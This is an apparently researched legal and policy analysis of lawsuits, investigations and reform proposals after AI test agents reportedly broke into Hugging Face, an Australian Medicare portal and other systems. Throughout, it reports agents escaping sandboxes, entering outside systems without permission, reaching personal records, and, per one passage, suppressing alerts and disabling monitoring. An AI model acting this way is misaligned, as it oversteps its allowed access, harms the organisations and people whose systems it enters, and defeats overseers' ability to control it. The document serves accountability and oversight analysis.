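Attorneys general can also demand records before they know whether anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law. Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury to get records before an indictment, but a grand jury looks for crimes and works in secret.

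| Route | Who can use it | Mental state to prove | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge under the CFAA | Federal prosecutors | Intentional unauthorised access, for most offences | Prison, fines |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, or a private party that lost money or property | Usually none | Injunction and restitution, plus penalties if a public official sues |
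| Public nuisance | Mostly public officials | Often knowledge of the danger | Order to remove the danger or pay for its removal |
| California Penal Code section 502, civil claim | Owner or lessee of the computer or data | Knowledge | Damages, injunction |
| Negligence | Whoever suffered the harm | Carelessness | Damages |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | None | Order to change practices |

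### The states' investigations

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced the first subpoena on 24 August, three weeks after 15 states sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records. Unlike the letter, the subpoena requires OpenAI to deliver the documents. Marshall wants to know whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure its products' safety violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

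Consumer law fits this case poorly because the agents attacked another company and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI did not sell. Alabama would have a stronger case if OpenAI had told its customers that it tested models safely. The state could then sue over that false assurance, regardless of whom the agents attacked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation covered the Hugging Face breach and other incidents involving OpenAI's models. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over other matters. On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent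 oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Delaware also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November 2026). Delaware and California have unusual influence over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company and state attorneys general supervise charities. Both states reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. After a year-and-a-half investigation, Bonta said California had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in the state (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The two states could therefore examine whether OpenAI has kept its commitments, as well as whether it misled consumers. They have no comparable history with most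 other AI developers.

### California's complaint

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He also sued 100 unnamed "Does", a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities have a public nuisance removed.

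The deception claim is probably easier to prove. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI itself has described the alarms in May and June. California would still have to show what the company promised and that the promise was likely to mislead people, but not that anyone relied on it.

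A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as a factory's smoke drifting over a town. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A break-in at one company would be weak support for this, so the other incidents in the complaint are important. They include cases at RubyGems, a library of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). California also alleges that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

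California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. It is much easier to prove that a company knew a kind of test was dangerous than to prove that it knew an agent was inside a particular server. OpenAI could reply that it has since changed its testing, so there is no continuing nuisance for a court to remove.

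California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (YAC News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack*, 2026). How much the difference matters depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The count might include both an agent that opens a blocked web page and one that takes over a server, and a company could reasonably publish only the second. If the unpublished incidents included break-ins at outside organisations, the public figure would be seriously misleading.

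The state also wants an injunction, restitution to those who lost money to the defendants, and disgorgement of the defendants' profits. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California would have to prove the number of violations at trial. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than OpenAI was spending each day in October to search its records. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, California courts charged $1,250 for each deceptive brochure or other communication, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022.

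California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", Johnson reports. YAC News writes that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents, whereas Johnson quotes the state's complaint about blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The two descriptions may refer to different responses. Bonta sued about seven weeks after the subpoena announced in October, which is not long for a company with some 50 petabytes of records to respond. But OpenAI could have supplied some things quickly, such as the list behind its count of more than 80 incidents.

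### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models. He told Boone that OpenAI had worked extensively and openly since July to understand and correct such behaviour. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals. The company told the BBC that it had been transparent with Bonta's office, and said it would keep working with the state on safety standards for the whole industry.

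Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all admitted that their models entered real systems. Similar incidents elsewhere rarely excuse a defendant, because an attorney general can choose which company to sue first. They are more relevant to the choice of remedy. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, so a competitor could go on running the same kind of test, whereas the legislature could set one rule for everyone.

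OpenAI also has a reasonable complaint that California is using its openness against it. The figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI. Bonta also cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and research it published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Developers' lawyers will notice that these disclosures became evidence. But publishing research on a danger also shows that a company knows about it, and it would be strange if publication excused the company from acting on the danger.

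Pusateri's reply does not fully answer the accusation of obstruction. Reports that OpenAI wrote or helped arrange are useful, but the company decided what went into them. An attorney general needs the underlying messages and transcripts to check whether managers had earlier warnings that the reports left out.

### How a nonprofit could sue

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit in New York, sued OpenAI on 29 September, seven weeks before California did. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. LASST is seeking an injunction and its legal fees, but not damages.

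LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. The section makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause someone or something else to do so. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning harmful software. Section 502 also allows civil suits, but only the owner or lessee of the computer or data involved can sue, and LASST is neither.

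The Unfair Competition Law offers a way around this. It treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so private plaintiffs can use it to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue. But since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to inform regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in, and gave three briefings.

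LASST's claim may be enough to let it sue in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. The doctors' association had diverted staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. OpenAI might answer that LASST exists to work on dangerous technology, so briefing regulators about an AI break-in was part of its ordinary work. Much will depend on what LASST's staff would otherwise have been doing.

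### A defence that section 1714.46 removes

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316) has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff claims that AI harmed them, it prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST cites the section against OpenAI, which LASST says both developed and deployed the agents.

The section prevents a company from blaming its software as if the software were an independent person, but it does not make the company liable for everything the software does. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else for part of it. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, including knowledge under section 502.

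Suppose the dental practice from the earlier example is in California and sues the developer under section 502 for the deleted appointments. The practice must show that the developer knowingly caused the access, and the engineer learned of it only the next morning. Section 1714.46 prevents the developer from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but still lets it argue that it did not know about the access. The practice would do better with a negligence claim. If the developer had carelessly left a gap in the sandbox, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent found the gap on its own.

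LASST tries to meet the knowledge requirement by alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. One team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, which is evidence that staff knew about some escapes. But nobody outside the company has published evidence that staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. LASST would have to persuade a court that knowing that agents might enter strangers' computers is the same as knowing that they were doing so.

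LASST also quotes agents that described the attack as "out of scope and unethical". To use those statements as proof of OpenAI's knowledge, a court would have to attribute an agent's beliefs to the company, as courts do with an employee's beliefs. Section 1714.46 does not require courts to do that. The state's suit largely avoids the problem, because California can win on unfair or misleading business practices without proving a breach of section 502.

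Even if LASST wins, the injunction it requests may not change much. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. If no employee knew about the next break-in, OpenAI would have the same excuse. An order to keep test agents off the internet, or to stop a test when an alarm sounds, would be easier to enforce. Judges may hesitate to write such technical rules, but OpenAI already has some that a court could make binding.

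### The Federal Trade Commission

Some of the people Johnson interviewed suggested that the FTC could treat agents' break-ins as unfair or deceptive practices and fine the developers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove intent for either.

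The unfairness test fits the incidents in which agents reached personal records, since the people in those records could not have protected themselves. It fits the July break-in less well, because the agents were mainly looking for material about a hacking test. The FTC has applied the test to computer security before. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the agency sue the Wyndham hotel group for poor security after hackers stole guests' card details.

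Fines are harder to obtain than the proposal implies. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its orders also have to be precise. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

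According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The inquiry might not deal with break-ins. If it does, a single federal order could cover practices that 50 states might otherwise regulate differently.

### If the victim does not sue

Hugging Face could itself sue OpenAI. As the owner of the computers, it can claim damages under section 502, and the CFAA allows civil suits by victims with at least $5,000 in losses. But even in a civil case, section 502 requires knowledge and the CFAA mostly requires intentional access. The CFAA also bars civil suits over negligently designed software. Hugging Face could claim negligence instead, though California courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

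Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and told *Wired* there were "structural reasons" it was not acting. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he saw no malicious intent, and the company has a continuing relationship with OpenAI. Hugging Face can still sue, because the time limit is two years under the CFAA and three under section 502. A private settlement might pay for its repairs sooner than a trial would, but the public would probably never see the evidence.

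A small victim may have no such relationship and still not sue. The dental practice could take its $6,000 loss to California's small claims court without a lawyer, but it would have little chance of obtaining the developer's transcripts there. A full lawsuit would cost more than the practice could recover. It could join a class action if many victims had suffered similar harm, but agents may harm each victim differently.

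When victims do not come forward, an attorney general or a group like LASST can still ask a court to stop the practice, but neither is a good way to recover the victims' losses. Civil penalties go to the government. Restitution normally returns what a defendant took from people, so it might not cover the hours that Hugging Face's staff spent rebuilding machines. The owners of the accounts that agents used in July would also have to bring their own claims for any losses.

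### Civil action compared with prosecution

Civil suits are most useful for obtaining records. Once a suit is under way, the plaintiff can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses. California may therefore get evidence through its suit that it did not get through subpoenas. But employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and in California the jury cannot hold their silence against them. A company can also ask the court to keep technical evidence secret, and in a case about hacking methods the judge will probably grant part of that request.

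Injunctions suit cases involving unsupervised agents better than punishment does. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, even if nobody meant any harm. A prosecutor can obtain similar changes through a deferred prosecution agreement, but only by threatening a charge that the law may not support.

Money is also easier to obtain through civil cases, but it may not come from the people responsible. When the company pays a penalty, the manager who approved a dangerous test may lose nothing. Companies often settle without admitting wrongdoing, so the public may never learn who made the decision.

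Civil suits are also slow after the first filing. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. AI models change within months, so an order issued after a long trial might regulate tests that developers no longer run. A preliminary injunction can take effect within weeks, but the plaintiff must first persuade a judge that it is likely to win.

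Civil action depends most on having a known defendant with money. OpenAI can pay a large judgment, while the debt-collection firm in the earlier example might go bankrupt, leaving the debtor to pursue the developer or the firm's insurer. If an agent runs on a downloaded model and nobody knows who started it, a victim can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena hosting companies for the operator's name. This works only if the companies still have the records. If the companies are abroad, a private plaintiff can't use the treaties that police use to get foreign evidence, and may spend more on finding the operator than the operator could pay.

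## How ready the institutions are and what reforms are proposed

Police forces and CERTs had too few specialists for ordinary cybercrime even before AI agents began breaking into computers. Hiring more would help, but it would not solve other problems that the 2026 cases exposed.

### Shortages that affect all cybercrime work

CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year, after the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The agency runs the voluntary channel that American companies can use to warn each other about an AI agent, and it has been writing the overdue rule that will make some reports compulsory.

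The FBI's online complaint centre received almost 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 per complaint. If the dental practice from the earlier example reported its $6,000 loss, the FBI would probably deal with many larger complaints first.

In England and Wales, police inspectors found in 2022 that more than 25,000 devices were waiting for forensic examination. The evidence in an agent case is mostly in server logs and transcripts, so it might avoid that queue, but logs can be overwritten while the case waits for an investigator. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption reported in 2024 that Britain's National Crime Agency was losing nearly a fifth of its cyber capacity each year, largely to better-paid jobs. Europol, the EU's police agency, can lend analysts to national forces, but it cannot arrest anyone or make up for shortages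 in 27 countries.

The workload of Australia's cyber agency, the ASD, is also growing. It issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

*Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTech Review, 2024) reports that a national audit in June 2024 rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective. The audit also found the agency poorly placed to keep services running or restore them after a major breach. An AI agent later entered the agency's Medicare portal, but the audit is weak evidence about that case because the portal kept running and the agency had trouble recognising an urgent email.

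To address these general problems, *Securing Our Future*, a plan from Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, adds A$89.3 million over four years for the national cyber strategy, including more exercises. The annual amount, about A$22 million, is roughly OpenAI's monthly spending in October on searching its own records. After the Medicare breach, the government also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

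More staff would have made a modest difference in 2026. A larger FBI cyber team would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. At Services Australia, having more people to read the inbox might have saved a day or two out of 97.

### Gaps peculiar to agents

An investigator in an agent case has to read millions of words of transcripts, judge whether the agent's stated reason matters, and work out which safeguards a developer had switched off. These are unusual skills, and most of the AI training that police receive is about criminals who use AI for fraud, abuse images or hacking. In March 2025 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, concluded that British police were poorly equipped even for those crimes. They proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency. The taskforce would be a sensible place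 for people who can read transcripts, although its purpose would be to catch offenders.

Police also need models that will process real attack code, as Hugging Face did. A police laboratory would have to buy some computers and sign a contract, so this is one of the cheapest improvements available.

Official exercises have mostly prepared responders for incidents other than harmful acts by unsupervised AI agents. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, held two AI exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, with more than 50 specialists from government and companies. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, where participants responded to a simulated incident at a financial company. About 150 people contributed to the work.

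The main result of the exercises was CISA's January 2025 playbook on sharing information. The organisers concluded that companies needed to know what to report, whom to report it to, and what the government would do with the information. But the playbook defines an AI incident as one that endangers an AI system, another system that depends on it, or the information they hold. In July, the AI system was the intruder, a situation the exercises did not focus on.

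A more useful exercise would start with OpenAI's email arriving at Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. Participants would have to recognise that the email described an intrusion, find out what OpenAI knew, and decide whom to call. The exercise would take half a day and a few dozen people, and Australia's expanded exercise programme could pay for it.

### Australia's rapid review

Australia has gone furthest in asking whether its institutions can handle an agent's break-in. On 24 September 2026, the day the Medicare breach became public there, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on five matters:

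- what companies and agencies should report, when and to whom;
- which government bodies should take charge and share information;
- what AI companies should have to tell the government during an incident;
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter such incidents;
- how to strengthen the government's own systems.

The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies knew the case well, but several were also reviewing their own conduct. Services Australia, for example, had confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email and taken another four to tell the Prime Minister's office.

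On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but at least two commit the government only to considering a reform. The third is to "consider" mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour (an AI acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents. The eighth is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to criminal law, in consultation with the Australian Federal Police and others. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the third recommendation sets no start date.

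The table compares some of the recommendations with what happened in the Medicare case.

| Recommendation | Likely effect if it had been in force |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting with a deadline | With a 72-hour limit, notice by 15 August instead of 10 September |
| Protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses | Possibly an earlier email, if fear of legal consequences contributed to the delay |
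| AI training for agency staff | A better chance that someone would recognise the email as notice of an intrusion |
| Fewer government systems reachable from the internet | Little for the portal, which existed to publish statistics, but possibly fewer internal files within reach |
| More capacity at the AI Safety Institute | Expert help with OpenAI's transcripts, if somebody had called the institute |
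| Adding AI risks to national crisis plans | Probably none, because the incident was too small |

Crisis planners have the firmest deadline and must report their findings by the end of 2026. The review also urges the government to encourage leading AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia. That could give officials better contacts at the companies, but it could also make the government reluctant to penalise companies it wants to attract.

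None of these measures would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the intrusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government is considering duties that might have done so. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, manage serious risks from their models, and allow independent evaluation. They would also have to notify the government rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond when standards change. Security controls that included monitoring test agents for unauthorised internet access could have caught the Medicare agent in June.

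A new regulator would enforce these duties with what Albanese called significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society is arguing for its own members, but its objection is sound, because a regulator without staff who can read transcripts would have to trust the developer's summary of them.

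Requiring a separate report for every near miss could take up too much of a regulator's time. Suppose a developer runs a million tests a month, and in one of every thousand an agent tries to reach a blocked address. If an official spends half an hour on each of the 1,000 reports, the regulator needs about three full-time staff to handle one company's harmless failures. Developers could instead send monthly totals for blocked attempts and individual reports only when an agent gets out.

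### The proposed offence and the unpublished findings

The review suggests two possible changes to criminal law, which the government could combine. One would punish egregious breaches of the new regulatory duties. The other would create a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it develops a model that engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent ...". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the second as a world first.

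The failure-to-prevent offence would avoid the main obstacle in the Medicare case, because prosecutors would not have to prove that an employee knew about the intrusion. They could ask why OpenAI was still running agents with inadequate controls in June, after staff had seen other agents reaching the internet without permission in May. A reporting duty backed by penalties would address the weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email better than the offence would.

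As worded, the proposal covers only developers. In the debt-collection example, the AI company could be guilty even if the firm had given the agent a banking password and told it to be persistent, while the firm could be prosecuted only for a different offence. A company that publishes a downloadable model could also be charged over an agent it could not stop, unless courts read "reasonable steps" to mean steps before release. Adding deployers would make the offence fairer, but it would create compliance work for thousands of ordinary businesses.

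Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks punishing companies isn't enough. According to Bot Mutiny, he said it was "almost impossible to fine them enough" and wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. Setting fines as a share of revenue would partly address the difficulty of punishing wealthy companies. The threat of prison would give executives a stronger reason to be careful, but imprisoning them is hard to justify unless prosecutors prove that they personally ignored a danger.

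It remains unclear whether anyone referred the Medicare case to the Australian Federal Police. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. Bot Mutiny cites a report in *The Guardian* that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, and he did not directly say whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the current Criminal Code, that argument is a strong defence to the main hacking charges.

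A police investigation could have tested the defence by obtaining staff messages from before 19 June. If the messages showed only that OpenAI's staff knew agents sometimes got out, prosecutors would probably still have lacked proof of knowledge. But the public would have a better explanation of why no charges were brought than it got from a press conference where a question went unanswered.

The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Details of an unrepaired server should stay secret, but the government could remove those and publish the rest. Defence minister Richard Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check that, and documents released two weeks later made the response look less impressive. Information Age reported that the emails and messages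 about the nine-day delay became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

### Experts inside the companies

A separate Australian parliamentary inquiry wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee, which includes members of both main parties, wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

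An expert at OpenAI could have made the biggest difference on 27 June, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue. With no stake in finishing the test, the expert might have asked why agents were using a message board. The expert would also have known about the Medicare incident by 12 August and could have told the Australian government that day.

The United States does something similar with nuclear power. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant, where they can attend meetings and walk around the site. Paying a few experts to work as inspectors at each large AI developer would cost little compared with the developers' spending. It would be harder to find people who understand the work and don't hope to be hired by the company. Inspectors who share an office with engineers for years may also come to see things their way, a risk the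 American programme limits by rotating inspectors between plants.

Australia also has little leverage over companies that train their models elsewhere. An American company was testing OpenAI's agents when they reached the Medicare portal, so a condition on training in Australia would not have covered them. To cover such tests, Australia would need the company's consent, an agreement with the United States, or a rule tied to selling models to Australian customers.

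### An accident board for AI

METR has urged developers to allow independent root-cause investigations after serious incidents. Its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed the need for this, because OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and limited what they could publish. A public investigator with legal powers could also have covered the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's network.

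The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can demand records, question witnesses under oath and examine wreckage, but it cannot fine anyone or bring charges. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

A safety investigation that doesn't assign blame can still criticise the company. The NTSB investigated the Uber crash in Tempe and criticised Uber's safety culture, while prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A similar board for AI could examine decisions that criminal law tends to miss, such as launching tens of thousands of agents without anyone monitoring them individually.

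The NTSB has about 400 employees and an annual budget of roughly $140 million. An AI board could start with a few dozen people, because it would have far fewer cases and no wreckage to collect. Its staff would be expensive, though, and it would need a safe place to keep and rerun dangerous models.

Speed is a serious objection to investigating AI incidents the way air accidents are investigated. A full air-accident investigation commonly takes a year or more, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model and rebuilt the test. Aviation investigators address this by publishing a preliminary report, normally within about 30 days, and issuing urgent recommendations whenever they find a danger. After the July attack, investigators could have used a preliminary report in mid-August to warn other developers that agents might communicate through shared storage. Lessons about aircraft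 also stay relevant longer because the designs remain in service for decades. Lessons about agents may last longest when they concern the company's practices, such as who has authority to stop a test.

The United States had a partial equivalent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, created by executive order in 2021. In a 2024 report, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But it relied on voluntary cooperation, and its members included security industry executives who might have to judge competitors or customers. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. The executive branch can shut down such a board in a day, so an AI board would be safer with its own statute.

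Australia already has such a statute, the Cyber Security Act 2024, which created a Cyber Incident Review Board. The board conducts no-fault reviews and can require companies to hand over documents. It can examine incidents that involve new methods or technologies, which seems to describe the Medicare case. The government gave the review to PM&C instead. PM&C could start at once, whereas the board normally has to wait until the immediate response is over. But the board would have been more independent and would have had to publish a report.

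### Candour and self-incrimination

If a law requires companies to report incidents and also makes those incidents crimes, companies must supply evidence against themselves. Under American and Australian law, individuals can generally refuse to incriminate themselves, but companies cannot. An engineer who has to write the company's report may therefore be safer saying as little as possible, even though safety investigators need a detailed account.

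Aviation has several separate protections for people who report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone studies the reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the same mistake from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and they had no recent violations. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. EU law also protects aviation staff who report, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

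American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use much of the factual material behind them. If the Attorney General decides, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes over as lead investigator.

The ten-day condition is especially useful for AI incidents because it limits protection to companies that report promptly. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare intrusion before sending its email, so it would have lost its protection under a similar rule.

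Australia's review suggests extending the country's existing "limited use" rules. These restrict what the ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. In general, a regulator can't use that information to pursue the company for a civil breach, but it can obtain the same facts with its own powers. In the United States, CIRCIA will give similar protection to compulsory reports. The report itself can't be used in court, but the underlying facts will remain available.

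The protection for reports could be narrow or broad. Suppose an engineer reports that an agent has entered the dental practice's system. A narrow rule would stop a prosecutor from showing the report to a jury, but the prosecutor could subpoena the transcripts and rely on those. A broader rule would also exclude evidence that the prosecutor found because of the report. That could make prosecution almost impossible, because agents' break-ins, unlike most plane crashes, often come to light only because the developer reports them, as in the Medicare case and Anthropic's first three incidents. The narrow rule is the better choice, even though it will leave some companies' lawyers nervous.

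A fair objection is that aviation's arrangements depend on a shared interest in safety. A pilot who hides a fault may die because of it, whereas an AI engineer's mistake usually harms a stranger. The case for protection is therefore weaker for AI companies than for pilots. It is strongest for individual engineers, who control little of the budget and are most likely to be blamed. California used OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit, so companies have reason for concern, but full immunity would have left the state unable to act on more than 80 losses of control.

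### Bills and new laws in the United States

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is the most direct attempt to deal with hacking by agents. If it had been law in July, prosecutors might have had a case against OpenAI, by arguing that the company lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agents could hack. The bill would not have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder any sooner, because it imposes liability only after the event. Developers and businesses that use agents would bear most of the cost, through insurance, monitoring and legal advice, and the burden would be greatest for small deployers.

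Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine those that deploy a model without complying at least $1 million a day. Government testers might have discovered how readily the research model looked for ways out of a sandbox. But the bill mainly covers models that a company is about to release, and the model behind most of the July attack was still in internal testing. The government's tests could also cause break-ins, as the UK AI Security Institute's July test did, unless the department isolates them well.

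New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's 15 days. It defines an incident largely as California does, and the Medicare breach was probably too minor to count, so the shorter deadline would not have helped in that case.

The two Senate bills have little time left. They will lapse if they do not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.
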